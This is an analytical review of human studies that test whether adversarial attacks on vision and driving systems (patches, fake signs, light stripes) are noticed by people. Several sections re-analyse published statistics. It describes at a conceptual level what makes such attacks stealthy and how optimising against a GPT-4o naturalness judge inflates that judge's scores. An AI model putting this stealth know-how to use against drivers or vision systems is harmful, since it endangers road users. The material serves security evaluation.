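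Twenty volunteers scored images of seven camouflage methods, and GPT-4o scored the same images using four prompts. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the volunteers' was 0.60 with a plain prompt and 0.93 with the full prompt.

The 0.93 sounds conclusive, but it comes from just seven pairs of averages, one for each method. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation r from n pairs is:

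z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 1.70

SE = 1 / √(n − 3) = 0.50

The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.61 to 0.99. Xie and colleagues also chose the best of four prompts using the same images on which they report its performance, which tends to inflate the result. A correlation between averages gives little information about GPT-4o's accuracy on single images, yet the dataset consists of single-image scores.

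GPT-4o also rated the worst camouflage much higher than the volunteers did. It gave CAMOU an average of 3.6, compared with the volunteers' 1.6, and gave TCEGA, another conspicuous method, 4.5, compared with their 2.3.

In a second study in the same paper, which covers nine methods, the published average scores from GPT-4o and people have a correlation of 0.76. People rated LAP and NAP lower than in the first study. Both had scored about 5.4, above a method called TPA, but in the second study they scored 3.7 and 3.5, below TPA. The second study included more convincing camouflage, which may have made LAP and NAP look worse by comparison. A model that matches human scores in one study may therefore not match them in another.

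Newer models now do some of this work. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT-6.1 Sol to rate logos with colours designed to mislead vision-language models. Both rated the team's method as the most natural of the attacks in both visible and infrared images. This agreement is limited evidence that the model can predict human ratings, because if the comparison included all five methods from the main experiments, two judges choosing at random would agree on a winner one time in five. The team also added the logos to the images digitally, so nobody rated a printed logo on clothing.

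### When an attack is optimised against its own judge

Xie and colleagues built their GPT-4o scores into an attack called UYE. Attack software cannot calculate how each pixel affects GPT-4o's answer, so they trained a smaller network to reproduce the 5,000 scores. The software then looked for car camouflage that misled detectors and got a high score from the smaller network. Both GPT-4o and human volunteers rated the finished design. The table gives some results from this second study. DAC is the method from *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*.

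| Car | GPT-4o's score | Volunteers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.23 | Not reported |
| UYE | 5.86 | 6.02 |
| DAC | 5.10 | 6.13 |
| UPC | 4.95 | 5.83 |
| TPA | 4.59 | 4.80 |
| NAP | 4.98 | 3.50 |
| LAP | 4.79 | 3.65 |

GPT-4o rated UYE 0.75 points higher than DAC, but the volunteers rated it 0.12 points lower. A difference of 0.12 could easily be chance, so people probably found the two about equally natural. UYE has a clear lead only in the scores from GPT-4o, which was used to optimise it. The volunteers still rated UYE comfortably above most of the other methods, so the optimisation may have brought some real improvement as well as inflating GPT-4o's score.

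GPT-4o also rated UYE as more natural than an unaltered car, which scored 5.23. Optimisation cannot fully explain this, because GPT-4o gave 5.60 to a plain pattern that only matched the background and had not been tuned to the judge. An ordinary car should get close to full marks for naturalness, as the purple bus did in the prompt. The unaltered car's lower score suggests that GPT-4o was partly rating something else, perhaps how well the car blended into the scene. The volunteers' scores for the unaltered car would have helped to settle this.

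The paper's tests of different settings point to a similar problem. Without a penalty for straying from the background pattern, adding the judge to the loss raised GPT-4o's score from 3.78 to 6.32. But the attention on the car predicted by DeepGaze, a model of where people look, barely changed, going from 0.395 to 0.393. The new pattern might really have looked more natural while remaining just as conspicuous, or it might have exploited a weakness in the judge. Human ratings of both patterns would distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include any.

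An imperfect predictor of human ratings inevitably overrates the images it scores highly. If its scores have a correlation of r with people's ratings, images it scores z standard deviations above average will, on average, be only r · z standard deviations above average in people's ratings. DPA's correlation is 0.55, so people would rate an image that it scores two standard deviations above average about 1.1 standard deviations above average.

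This calculation applies to images chosen from an existing pool. Optimising an image can give worse results, because the software may find patterns unlike any that researchers tested the judge on. The judge is also an image network, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial attack.

*SeamCam* (2026), a study of animal camouflage, shows the effect more directly. It compares two automated scores with the choices of people who decided which of two pictures hid an animal better. The paper's own score agreed with people about 79% of the time, and an older one, CamOT, about 53%, barely better than guessing. When the researchers tuned an image generator to do well on CamOT, its CamOT score rose, but there was no matching improvement on the paper's score. The generator they tuned on the paper's score came first on that score, which could also be a result of the tuning and not of better camouflage.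 Its lead is more credible, though, because it also came first on two measures of image realism that are separate from the camouflage scores.

Researchers can avoid this problem by not using the judge to design the attack. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes this approach with a patch that misleads models that use infrared cameras. Its method does not optimise the naturalness score. The paper describes the score as only a "perceptual sanity check" and warns readers not to interpret it as invisibility in infrared.

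## Tests of whether people can spot the artifact and still read the object

In a detection task, researchers show people altered and unaltered images and ask which ones are altered. In a recognition task, people name the object, and researchers check whether the artifact causes them, like the machine, to misidentify it. Answers in both tasks can be marked right or wrong, unlike naturalness ratings, which are opinions.

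### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of altered images that people call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that they call altered. Someone who calls every image altered has a hit rate of 100% without detecting anything, so a hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines the two:

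d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula assumes that each image looks odd to a person to some degree, and that the person answers "altered" when this perceived oddness passes a threshold. Perceived oddness follows one bell curve for unaltered images and another for altered ones, and d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves.

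A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones. If half of the images are altered and people don't favour either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct answers, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. The table shows three invented groups.

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |
| C | 53% | 2% | 0.08 + 2.05 = 2.13 |

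Groups A and B have the same hit rate, but B says "altered" much more readily and is much worse at telling altered images from unaltered ones. Group C is as sensitive as A but misses nearly half of the altered images because it is cautious about saying "altered". Hit rates alone would make A and B look equal and C look the easiest to fool.

Instructions can change how readily participants report an artifact. If researchers tell them to mark an image only when they are sure, the hit rate falls, even though the artifact is no harder to see.

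### Searching for a patch

The 2021 study by Bai and colleagues is one of the few that allow this calculation, because it included natural images. The team prepared 100 digital images, of which 50 had the new patch and the rest had a patch of one of two older kinds or no patch. Participants chose one of five sets of 20 images and marked every image in which they noticed a synthetic patch. The team collected 102 answer sheets online. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

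| Image | Marked as having a patch | d′ compared with natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 12.15% | – |
| Bai and colleagues' patch | 36.96% | 0.83 |
| PS-GAN patch | 89.90% | 2.44 |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 93.63% | 2.69 |

People missed most of the new patches but still did better than chance. A d′ of 0.83 means that someone shown one patched and one natural image, and asked to pick the patched one, would be right about 72% of the time. For the patch by Brown and colleagues, the figure would be about 97%. The new patch is therefore much harder to find than the older ones, but the paper's conclusion that its patches are "nonobservable" is too strong.

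The values are approximate, partly because pooling everyone's answers tends to understate d′ when some people say "patch" more readily than others. The false-alarm rate may also depend on very few pictures. If the 50 remaining images were split evenly among the two older patches and no patch, only about 17 had no patch, or three or four in each set.

Mixing the patches could also have affected the answers. Someone who has just seen a glaring patch may assume that all synthetic patches look like that and overlook a faint one. But obvious patches might instead encourage people to search harder. A separate group that saw only natural images and the new patches would show which effect was stronger.

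Bai and colleagues also had people rank four images at a time by how natural they looked, from 4 for the most natural to 1 for the least. Natural images averaged 3.55 and images with the new patch averaged 3.08, a gap that looks small next to the one in the detection task. An image can evidently rank well for naturalness and still contain a patch that many people find when they search.

### Pairs with a "both clean" option

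Participants in *IAP*, the 2025 paper on patches that blend into a picture, had more help. (Bai and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different patch method.) Each of the 28 participants saw 20 pairs of images, with the clean image beside its altered version. Ten pairs used the new method and ten used MPGD, which changes each pixel value in the patch by at most 16 out of 255. Most participants (82%) were already familiar with adversarial examples.

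Participants could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They answered correctly 4.2% of the time for the new method and 94.5% of the time for MPGD, or about 12 and 265 times out of 280 for each method.

The score can be as low as 4.2%, far below what guessing left or right would give, because people can also answer "both clean". If they had to choose a side, those who saw no difference would guess and be right half of the time, so an invisible patch would score 50%. With the "both clean" option, they don't have to guess, and an invisible patch can score close to 0%.

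If everyone who failed to pick out the altered image had answered "both clean" and then had to choose a side, guessing alone would have raised the score to about 52%. The real figure might have been higher, because people with only a faint hunch often do better than chance when they have to choose, and the "both clean" option lets them ignore the hunch.

The number of people who wrongly picked the clean image also matters. If 12 answers named the altered image and 12 named the clean one, people were probably guessing, but if none named the clean one, a few people probably saw something.

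Every pair contained one altered image, so "both clean" was never the right answer. The study therefore has no false-alarm rate for pairs without an alteration, and nobody can calculate d′ from it in the usual way. Including ten pairs of identical clean images would have solved this and shown how often suspicious participants pick a side when neither image is altered.

Even so, the study is good evidence that the digital patches are hard to see. The participants had a clean copy for comparison and knew what adversarial images were. They easily spotted the MPGD patches, which shows that they were paying attention. It also shows that a cap of 16 does not ensure that a change is hard to see when it is confined to a patch and the original is next to it. As in the earlier study, though, the obvious patches may have led some people to expect every alteration to be obvious.

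The result does not extend to printed patches. The digital attack starts with the pixels already at that spot in the picture and mostly adjusts their brightness, so the patch contains the background it covers. A sticker covers the background with ink and paper. *IAP* also reports a separate physical test that used patches made differently. Each started from a picture of a sticker and was designed to work in several positions. The printed patches succeeded in 70% of attacks on average, but the paper reports no test of whether people noticed them.

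### Real frames and computer-made ones

When a patch covers a whole pair of spectacle frames, people have no clean version to compare it with. In their study of adversarial generative nets (AGN), Sharif and colleagues instead asked people to judge whether frames were real. This question also has a right answer, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real frames that people call fake. The test needs real frames as a control because some genuine designs are garish, and people may think those are fake too.

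Sharif and colleagues report that AGN could produce frames that were inconspicuous to participants, while their earlier method produced more conspicuous ones. They also tried to improve the earlier method by limiting how far the frames' colours could move from a single solid colour. A limit of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, weakened the attack so much that it succeeded in at most 13% of attempts to impersonate someone else, even without printing. A looser limit of 0.47 kept most of the attack's strength but did not make the frames less conspicuous.

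This is evidence that keeping pixel changes small doesn't ensure an ordinary appearance. Plain frames with faint blotches may differ little from the original in pixel values and still look unlike any product people have seen. AGN is trained on real frames, so it can change the colours a great deal and still produce something that resembles a real design. The test measures whether people can tell where a design came from, which is closer to naturalness than to conspicuousness.

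*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) isolated the effect of an attack more precisely by using unaltered generated pictures as a control. The researchers generated pictures of scenes and objects with a neural network, then altered some of them to fool a classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether pictures were real or generated. They called 74.7% of the unaltered pictures real, compared with 74.3% of those altered with fine noise and 70.8% of those altered in style.

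If we count "fake" as "altered", the hit rates are 25.7% for the noise and 29.2% for the change in style, against a false-alarm rate of 25.3%. The d′ values are about 0.01 and 0.12, both close to zero. Without the unaltered generated pictures, a reader might have blamed the attack for "fake" answers that were nearly all due to the picture generator. The equivalent control for AGN would be frames from the same generator before it was trained to fool a face recognition system.

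The workers were judging whether a picture was real, not looking for adversarial changes. Someone comparing it with the original might have spotted an alteration that did not make the picture look more fake.

### How these tests differ from daily life

Detection tasks make artifacts easier to find than they would be on a street. Participants know that some images contain an alteration, so they look for one. In the study by Bai and colleagues, at least half of the images had a patch, whereas a driver may pass thousands of signs without encountering one. People usually become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare.

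The d′ values can give a rough idea of what this reluctance does. Suppose that people raise the alarm for only 1% of ordinary images instead of 12%, and that their sensitivity stays the same. For the new patch:

z(hit rate) = 0.83 + z(1%) = 0.83 − 2.33 = −1.50

This corresponds to a hit rate of about 7%, down from 37%. For the patch by Brown and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 64%, down from 94%. People miss both patches more often when they don't expect them, but they still spot the conspicuous one most of the time. These figures account only for people's greater reluctance to report a patch. People busy with another task will probably also be less sensitive, so studies of drivers are needed.

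*IAP* shows people a clean copy beside the altered image, so they can compare the two part by part and notice a slight change in brightness that would look like ordinary shading in a single image. People on the street can only compare an object with their memory of similar ones, so this kind of test is a poor measure of how many passers-by would notice the artifact.

Unlimited time has a similar effect. People who study a picture for a minute can examine every part of it, while a driver may look at a sign for less than a second. A time limit makes a test more realistic for drivers, but not for a maintenance crew or a guard.

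Photographs on a screen can also hide details that people would see in person. A stop sign shown 5 cm wide on a screen 60 cm away fills as much of the visual field as a real 76 cm sign about nine metres away. If the photograph is only 224 pixels wide and the sign fills its width, each pixel covers 3.4 mm of the sign. Finer flaws in the print may then disappear, although a person standing beside the sign could see them.

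Small screens make patches harder to spot. The patches made by Bai and colleagues were 40 pixels wide in images 299 pixels wide. If a phone displayed the image at a third of that width, the patch would be only about 13 pixels wide. People answer online surveys on their own devices, so some may miss a patch because their screen is small.

Cropping an image can make an artifact easier or harder to notice. A tight crop around a sign draws attention to the sign, which makes a sticker easier to find. But it also removes the other signs on the street, which might have shown that this one was unusual. With a patterned shirt, a crop that shows only the chest could hide that nobody else in the crowd is wearing anything similar.

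### When people misread the object too

If people also mistake an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign, the machine may only be classifying an ambiguous object as a person would. Such mistakes can also expose the attack, because a driver who cannot read a sign is likely to look at it more carefully.

*MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could still recognise altered objects, using computer models of seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas. The researchers changed an object's shape or surface colours until a classifier gave a wrong label chosen in advance. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw pictures of the altered objects for two seconds each and chose, with no time limit, between the true label and the attacker's label. They chose the true label 99.29% of the time.

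The study collected 3,820 answers from 49 people, and about 27 of the answers were wrong. The published procedure allowed each person at most 50 trials, or 2,450 in total, so the limit may have applied to each batch of pictures instead. This discrepancy is unlikely to change the conclusion because the result is so close to 100%. The study did not test unaltered objects as a control, but this is not a serious problem here because even if people had recognised every unaltered object, the attack would have lowered recognition by only 0.7 percentage points.

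All the pictures in the test had fooled a classifier, but people answered correctly nearly every time. The result applies only to computer-generated pictures of objects that nobody built.

Xiao and colleagues describe the study as a measure of "realism" and cite it as evidence that their changes are subtle. The study supports neither claim, because people will choose "aeroplane" over "bicycle" even if the aeroplane is lumpy and discoloured.

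The answer options also made recognition easy, since choosing between a car and a bicycle is much easier than choosing between several kinds of car. In the later survey for DAS, where most of the options were similar classes, participants correctly identified a car painted with the MeshAdv method only 36.6% of the time. The painted car was also a different artifact, so the answer options do not explain the whole gap.

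*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* gave its workers more labels to choose from. Its pictures belonged to twelve classes, ten of scenes and two of objects. Three workers labelled each picture, and the majority answer was correct for 99.2% of them. A majority vote hides some individual mistakes, however. If each worker has probability p of being right and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability:

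3p² − 2p³

A result of 99.2% would then mean individual workers were right about 95% of the time. That is still high, but one driver reading a sign has no majority to correct a mistake. Researchers should report individual answers as well as the vote.

### Fake signs that only machines should read

The fake signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* have the reverse requirement, that people should not recognize them as traffic signs. The paper's own attack, DiffSign, makes pictures that look like graffiti, logos or other street art but that a machine classifies as traffic signs.

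The 121 participants in the paper's survey answered two questions, one about reading the sign and one about whether the image looked ordinary. The table shows the share who answered yes to each. NDD is an earlier attack that has versions with and without the word STOP. SIB is an older attack that alters individual pixels.

| Image | "Do you think there is a real [sign type] in this image?" | "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" |
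|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | Not reported |
| NDD with the word STOP | 68% | 63% |
| NDD without the word | 26% | 18% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

The ordinary sign is a benign control for the question about reading. Counting yes answers for it as hits and yes answers for an attack as false alarms gives a d′ of 2.09 for DiffSign and 0.81 for NDD with the word. A high d′ is good for the attacker here because it means people can tell the fake from a real sign.

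SIB does as well as DiffSign on this question but much worse on the other. Asking both questions reveals this difference, which a single score would hide. The 41% is hard to judge because no figure is given for an ordinary sign. Pictures of ordinary murals on the same street would be an even better control, since DiffSign is meant to look like art, not like a sign.

An attacker needs a person to say that they do not see a real sign but that the image is likely to appear in daily life. For DiffSign, 79% gave the first answer and 41% gave the second. If the same people answered both questions about the same images, between 20% and 41% of them gave both answers. Narrowing this range would require the individual answers.

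Asking whether something is "real" also makes a "no" ambiguous. People might see only a painting of a ghost, which is what the attacker wants, or they might see a fake stop sign, which means they have noticed the deception. An open question such as "What is this?" would distinguish the two.

Another test in the same paper examined which features people rely on. The researchers generated stop sign attacks that lacked a real sign's shape, colour, text or pattern, or all four, with three examples of each kind. They then ran a detector on the designs and asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign.

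| Feature removed | People who saw a stop sign | Detector's success at finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

Without the text, people were almost as unlikely to see a stop sign as they were with everything removed, but the detector still found one 82% of the time. There were only three examples of each kind, so small differences in the table may reflect the particular pictures. The effect of the text is more credible because it also appears in the survey of 121 people, where adding the word STOP raised the share who saw a real sign in an NDD image from 26% to 68%. It also raised the share who thought the image belonged in daily life from 18% to 63%, probably because a red sign without the word looks unfinished. An attacker who leaves the word out to keep people from reading the sign therefore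 has to make the picture look ordinary in some other way. DiffSign does this, with partial success, by imitating street art.

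## Studies of what drivers notice and do

When a person supervises an automated car, an attack that fools the camera can still fail, because the driver can brake or take the wheel. To do so, the driver has to notice something, judge that it needs a response, and act in time. The chance of stopping the attack is the product of three probabilities:

P(stops the attack) = P(notices) × P(sees a need to respond, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having seen the need)

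Suppose 60% of drivers notice a strange mark on the road, 30% of those think it needs a response, and 80% of those act in time. About 14% of drivers then stop the attack. The result would be the same if only 18% noticed the mark but all of them thought it needed a response, and 80% still acted in time. Researchers who count only takeovers cannot distinguish these cases, although drivers in the first need to learn what the mark means and drivers in the second need help seeing it.

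A driver can also respond without suspecting an attack. Someone who mistakes a mark on the road for ice may slow down, which protects them just as well. Some drivers will notice nothing until the car swerves, so the time they have left to react also matters.

### Dirty patches and the 2.5-second standard

Automated lane centring steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested an attack on the lane centring in a December 2019 version of OpenPilot, an open-source driving system. The attack uses a road patch with pale marks that imitate dirt. Sato and colleagues inserted the patch digitally into recordings of real drives, and the simulated car left its lane on average about 0.9 seconds after the patch began to affect the steering. Researchers have since misled later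 versions of OpenPilot with other attacks.

They compared this with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, from a California handbook for commercial drivers. The handbook allows 1.75 seconds for a driver to see and recognise a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to respond physically. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds, so Sato and colleagues chose the shortest of the published figures. These figures describe braking in an ordinary car, but Sato and colleagues argue that they also suit steering in an automated car, because in both cases the driver has not yet started the action.

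Some drivers react faster than average. This hardly matters when only 0.9 seconds are available, because few people could recognise the problem and correct it that quickly. It matters more when the available time is closer to the average reaction time. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a real car into a dummy vehicle and measured 1.5 to 2.2 seconds between the collision warning and the impact. They conclude that this leaves a driver too little time, but a driver slightly faster than average could respond within 2.2 seconds.

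With the road patch, a driver who waits for the car to swerve will probably react too late. The driver would have to react to the patch itself, at least 2.5 seconds before the car leaves the lane.

### Would drivers take over because of dirt?

Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people with driving experience through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined that lane centring was steering their car on a local road. They saw still frames of the driver's view 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the attack would succeed, and said for each whether they would take over to avoid danger. The last frame came just before the patch began to affect the steering.

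The researchers said the survey was about drivers' decisions on different road surfaces, such as those with patches or scratches, and did not mention security. This avoided suggesting an attack but drew attention to the road surface, which probably made the marks easier to notice than on an ordinary drive.

Each participant also saw a road patch without the dirt, as a control. The table shows the results and the pixel distances, which are scaled so that 1 is the full range from black to white.

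| Patch | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Would take over at 3 or 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtlest pattern | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.201 | Under 15% |
| Middle pattern | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.200 | Under 15% |
| Most visible pattern | 0.071 | 0.109 | 0.200 | Under 20% |
| Plain patch | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Similar to the two subtler patterns |

More people chose to take over as the patch got closer, but even for the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% did so in the last frame. L1 and L2 rank the three patterns in the same order as the takeover rates. L∞ is almost identical for all three, so it doesn't predict the differences in people's reactions.

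Sato and colleagues conclude that the two subtler patterns look as innocent as a clean road patch. Their survey shows only that these patterns did not make many more people say they would take over. Some participants may have found the dirt peculiar and still decided to let the car drive on. The same problem affects the researchers' argument about pedestrians. They reason that in the last frame the patch is 7 metres from the driver's eyes, about as far as it might be from someone on the pavement, and that over 75% of participants did not find it suspicious at that distance. But the survey asked about taking control of a car, which a pedestrian cannot do. A pedestrian might report a strange patch that a driver would drive over.

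"Similar" rates could also hide a small difference. Suppose that five of the 100 people would take over only for the dirty patch and another five only for the plain one. The two rates would be equal, but the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points:

1.96 × √(5 + 5) / 100 = 0.062

The survey therefore cannot rule out that the dirt persuades a few more drivers in every hundred to take over.

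### What the plain patch controls for

The plain patch is a good control for the dirt, but the attacker also has to put down the patch. Testing whether the patch alone worries drivers requires a comparison with the unaltered road. Sato and colleagues showed participants the unaltered road at the start, but they accepted only people who said they would not take over there, so the sample's takeover rate on the unaltered road was necessarily zero.

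This rule was sensible because a driver who would take over on an empty, ordinary road is unlikely to use lane centring, and it also removed some people who answered at random. But it makes the increase from zero to the takeover rate for the plain patch hard to interpret. Some of those takeovers may be a real response to the patch, while others may come from people who answer inconsistently and happened to say "no" during the screening. Asking about the unaltered road again later in the survey would have helped to separate the two.

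Screening also makes the sample less cautious than drivers in general. Sato and colleagues do not say how many people they turned away. If they turned away only a few, the effect hardly matters, but if they turned away half of the applicants, the results describe an unusually trusting group. However, 79% of the participants had used some kind of lane centring, so most had some experience of the situation they were imagining.

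Sato and colleagues expect real takeover rates to be even lower, because patches on a highway are farther away and because digitally inserted patches may look less natural than real ones. The first reason is sound for highways. But real patches could also look less natural than inserted ones, since they would have edges and printing flaws that the inserted images lack.

### Why a patch on a truck scored 80%

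Zhou and colleagues got a very different result for another physical patch in their paper on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Thirty people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and looked at recordings on the screen of its driver-assistance system. One image showed a patch that researchers in an earlier study had put on the back of a truck. On seeing it, 80% of participants said they would take control.

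That is 24 people out of 30, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Chance cannot explain the gap between this and the figure of under 25% for the dirty road. Zhou and colleagues treat the result as evidence that physical patches fail to escape human notice, but the two studies differ in several ways that could have produced the gap:

- The object. Drivers expect dirt on a road. Zhou and colleagues describe the truck patch as large and conspicuous, and it sits directly ahead, on the vehicle that a driver has to watch.
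- The question. Sato and colleagues asked whether participants would take over. Zhou and colleagues asked whether participants noticed anything abnormal that would prompt them to take over, which suggests that there is something abnormal to find.
- The other images. Participants in the parked car also saw five sets of altered videos and enlarged stills. If they saw the truck afterwards, they had already had practice in looking for strange patterns.
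- The controls. Zhou and colleagues do not describe a benign control or any screening of people who would take over in normal traffic. Some participants might also have taken over for a truck with a large advertisement on it.

The object probably accounts for much of the gap, but the published results don't show how much. A study could measure this by showing the same people both artifacts, each with its own benign control, and asking the same question every time.

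Zhou and colleagues developed a digital attack in which software alters the camera images inside the car, so the driver could see the alterations only on the screen. For the two subtler versions, fewer than 20% of participants said they would take over when shown a still frame, and none said so when shown a video. The stills were enlarged, so it is unclear whether motion or size made the difference. With 30 participants, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

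### A simulated driver

Zhou and colleagues also tested their attack against a simulated driver, who intervened when the average change in the image passed a set threshold. At the default threshold of 15%, the attack caused a crash in 82.6% of simulations with automatic emergency braking disabled. The success rate was the same at any threshold above 1.5%, but it fell to 20.4% at a threshold of 1% and to zero at 0.5%.

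The attack could therefore work nearly always or never, depending on a threshold that nobody measured in people. The user study offers some support for a high threshold, since no participant wanted to take over after seeing the subtler videos. But people do not react to the average change across an image. A small, strange shape could alarm a driver who would ignore a much larger change in brightness caused by a cloud.

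### Stripes of light

Some attacks leave nothing on the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes one that uses sunlight to cast bright stripes, which a lane-detection system mistakes for lane markings. In a field test reported in the paper's 2026 revision, the stripes caused a car running a later version of OpenPilot to leave its lane and hit cardboard barriers.

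The researchers tested whether drivers would notice the attack by showing driving-simulator videos to 60 people with driving licences. They described the study to participants as an evaluation of driving videos in different weather. Participants pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal and again when it seemed to be over. The researchers counted a miss when a participant did not identify the attack while the stripes were visible.

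Participants missed the stripes in 80% of trials in clear weather and 85% on a wet road. In a clear-weather control video without stripes, they raised no alert in 86% of trials. The hit rate in clear weather is therefore 20% and the false-alarm rate 14%, which gives a sensitivity (d′, the measure that separates noticing from a general readiness to raise the alarm) of:

d′ = z(20%) − z(14%) = −0.84 + 1.08 = 0.24

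This is close to zero, so on these figures people could barely tell the video with stripes from the one without. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the wet road, so the same calculation isn't possible there.

However, the two clear-weather rates may not cover the same amount of time. The hit rate covers only the period when the stripes were visible, while the false-alarm rate seems to include alerts at any point in the control video. If the stripes were visible for half of the video and false alarms were spread evenly, the false-alarm rate for an equal period would be about 7%, and d′ would rise to about 0.6. The stripes would still be hard to notice, but easier to distinguish from an ordinary road than the unadjusted rates suggest.

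### How many trials were there?

The paper does not say how many trials lie behind each percentage. It gives an overall miss rate of 83.6%, although the average of 80% and 85% is 82.5%. If the overall figure pools all the trials, there must have been more of them on the wet road. With w as the wet road's share of the trials:

85w + 80(1 − w) = 83.6, so w = 0.72

Because of rounding, this share could be anywhere between about 61% and 83%. For example, 34 misses in 40 wet-road trials and 12 misses in 15 clear-weather trials would fit exactly. Other combinations fit too, but this one shows that the clear-weather result could depend on very few trials.

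Even if there were 60 clear-weather trials with stripes and 60 without, the results would be too uncertain to show that the two rates are equal. Treating all the trials as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 60) = 0.068

The measured difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 19 points. For d′, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. The stripes could therefore have no effect, or they could alert about 19 more drivers in every 100.

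The paper takes the two similar rates as a sign that people can hardly distinguish the stripes from ordinary light. But small studies often find similar rates because they cannot detect a moderate difference. Claiming that the rates are equal requires a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters. A margin of error of 5 points would require about 430 trials of each kind.

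### Who pressed the space bar, and why

The researchers excluded people who had guessed the purpose of the study. This is common practice, but here it could inflate the miss rate, because people who noticed the stripes were more likely to guess. Suppose the researchers excluded 10 of the 60 people, all 10 had seen the stripes, and 40 of the other 50 missed them. The reported miss rate would be 80%, compared with 67% for the whole group. The researchers did not report how many people they excluded.

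A missing key press doesn't prove that a person failed to see the stripes either. Participants pressed the key when something felt abnormal, so a person who saw two bright stripes and took them for sunlight through a fence had no reason to press it. An attacker does equally well whether people miss the stripes or misinterpret them, but the difference matters to a carmaker that wants to warn drivers about such attacks. A warning can teach drivers what the stripes mean, but it won't help much if they never see them.

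The car in the videos also moved unusually slowly. In the clear-weather video with stripes, it averaged 2.78 metres per second, or 10 km/h. At that speed, it takes about 11 seconds to pass 30 metres of road, compared with just over 2 seconds at 30 miles per hour. Participants therefore had plenty of time and, with no other traffic on the road, little else to look at. This makes the high miss rates more surprising, although a slow car on an empty road may have seemed too safe to worry about.

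### Ice, faulty software or an attack

Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 car owners in the United States for *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023). Participants rated normal and altered pictures of a stop sign and a road. The altered road had the dirty patch from the study by Sato and colleagues. On a seven-point scale, participants agreed much less that the altered pictures showed a stop sign or clear lane lines than that the normal ones did.

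The participants could therefore tell the altered scenes were different, at least when they saw both versions. The road pictures also differed in other ways, such as the size of a truck, but the researchers had told participants to focus on the lanes and expected these differences to matter little.

Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives of about 11 seconds. In one, the dirty patch made the car swerve into an oncoming truck. In the other, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and drove past it. Participants described what they thought had happened and rated possible causes.

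Of the 43 people who saw the crash, 28 mentioned a fault or confusion in the car's AI, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several thought the patch was ice or water. On average, participants did not believe that an attack caused either failure. People who saw the dirty-road video noticed that something had gone wrong, and many connected it with the mark on the road, but they explained it with things they already knew from driving.

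By contrast, most people who watched the stop sign video missed the car's failure as well as its cause. Of the 57 viewers, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that someone had tampered with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers overshoot stop signs so often that the violation did not stand out, or that the sign was too small or badly angled in the video.

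Participants said that they would take over in both situations, especially the one with the crash. In the survey by Sato and colleagues, most people would have let the car drive over the same kind of patch. The results seem to differ because Zhang and colleagues asked the question after participants had watched the car hit a truck, when they would naturally wish they had taken over. Their answers therefore reflect how they felt about the outcome and are weak evidence of whether the patch would have alerted them beforehand.

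### What drivers think the car can see

A driver who notices stickers on a stop sign has little reason to intervene if they believe that the car can still recognize it. In *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Garcia, Mishler and colleagues asked people about this belief. They recruited 281 people, with an average age of about 21, through a university's research participation system and kept the 205 who passed two attention checks. Participants saw pictures of a normal stop sign and one altered with a method from Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues. For each picture, they rated how strongly they agreed that it showed a stop sign and that current AI would classify it as one. They were not told that the alteration was malicious.

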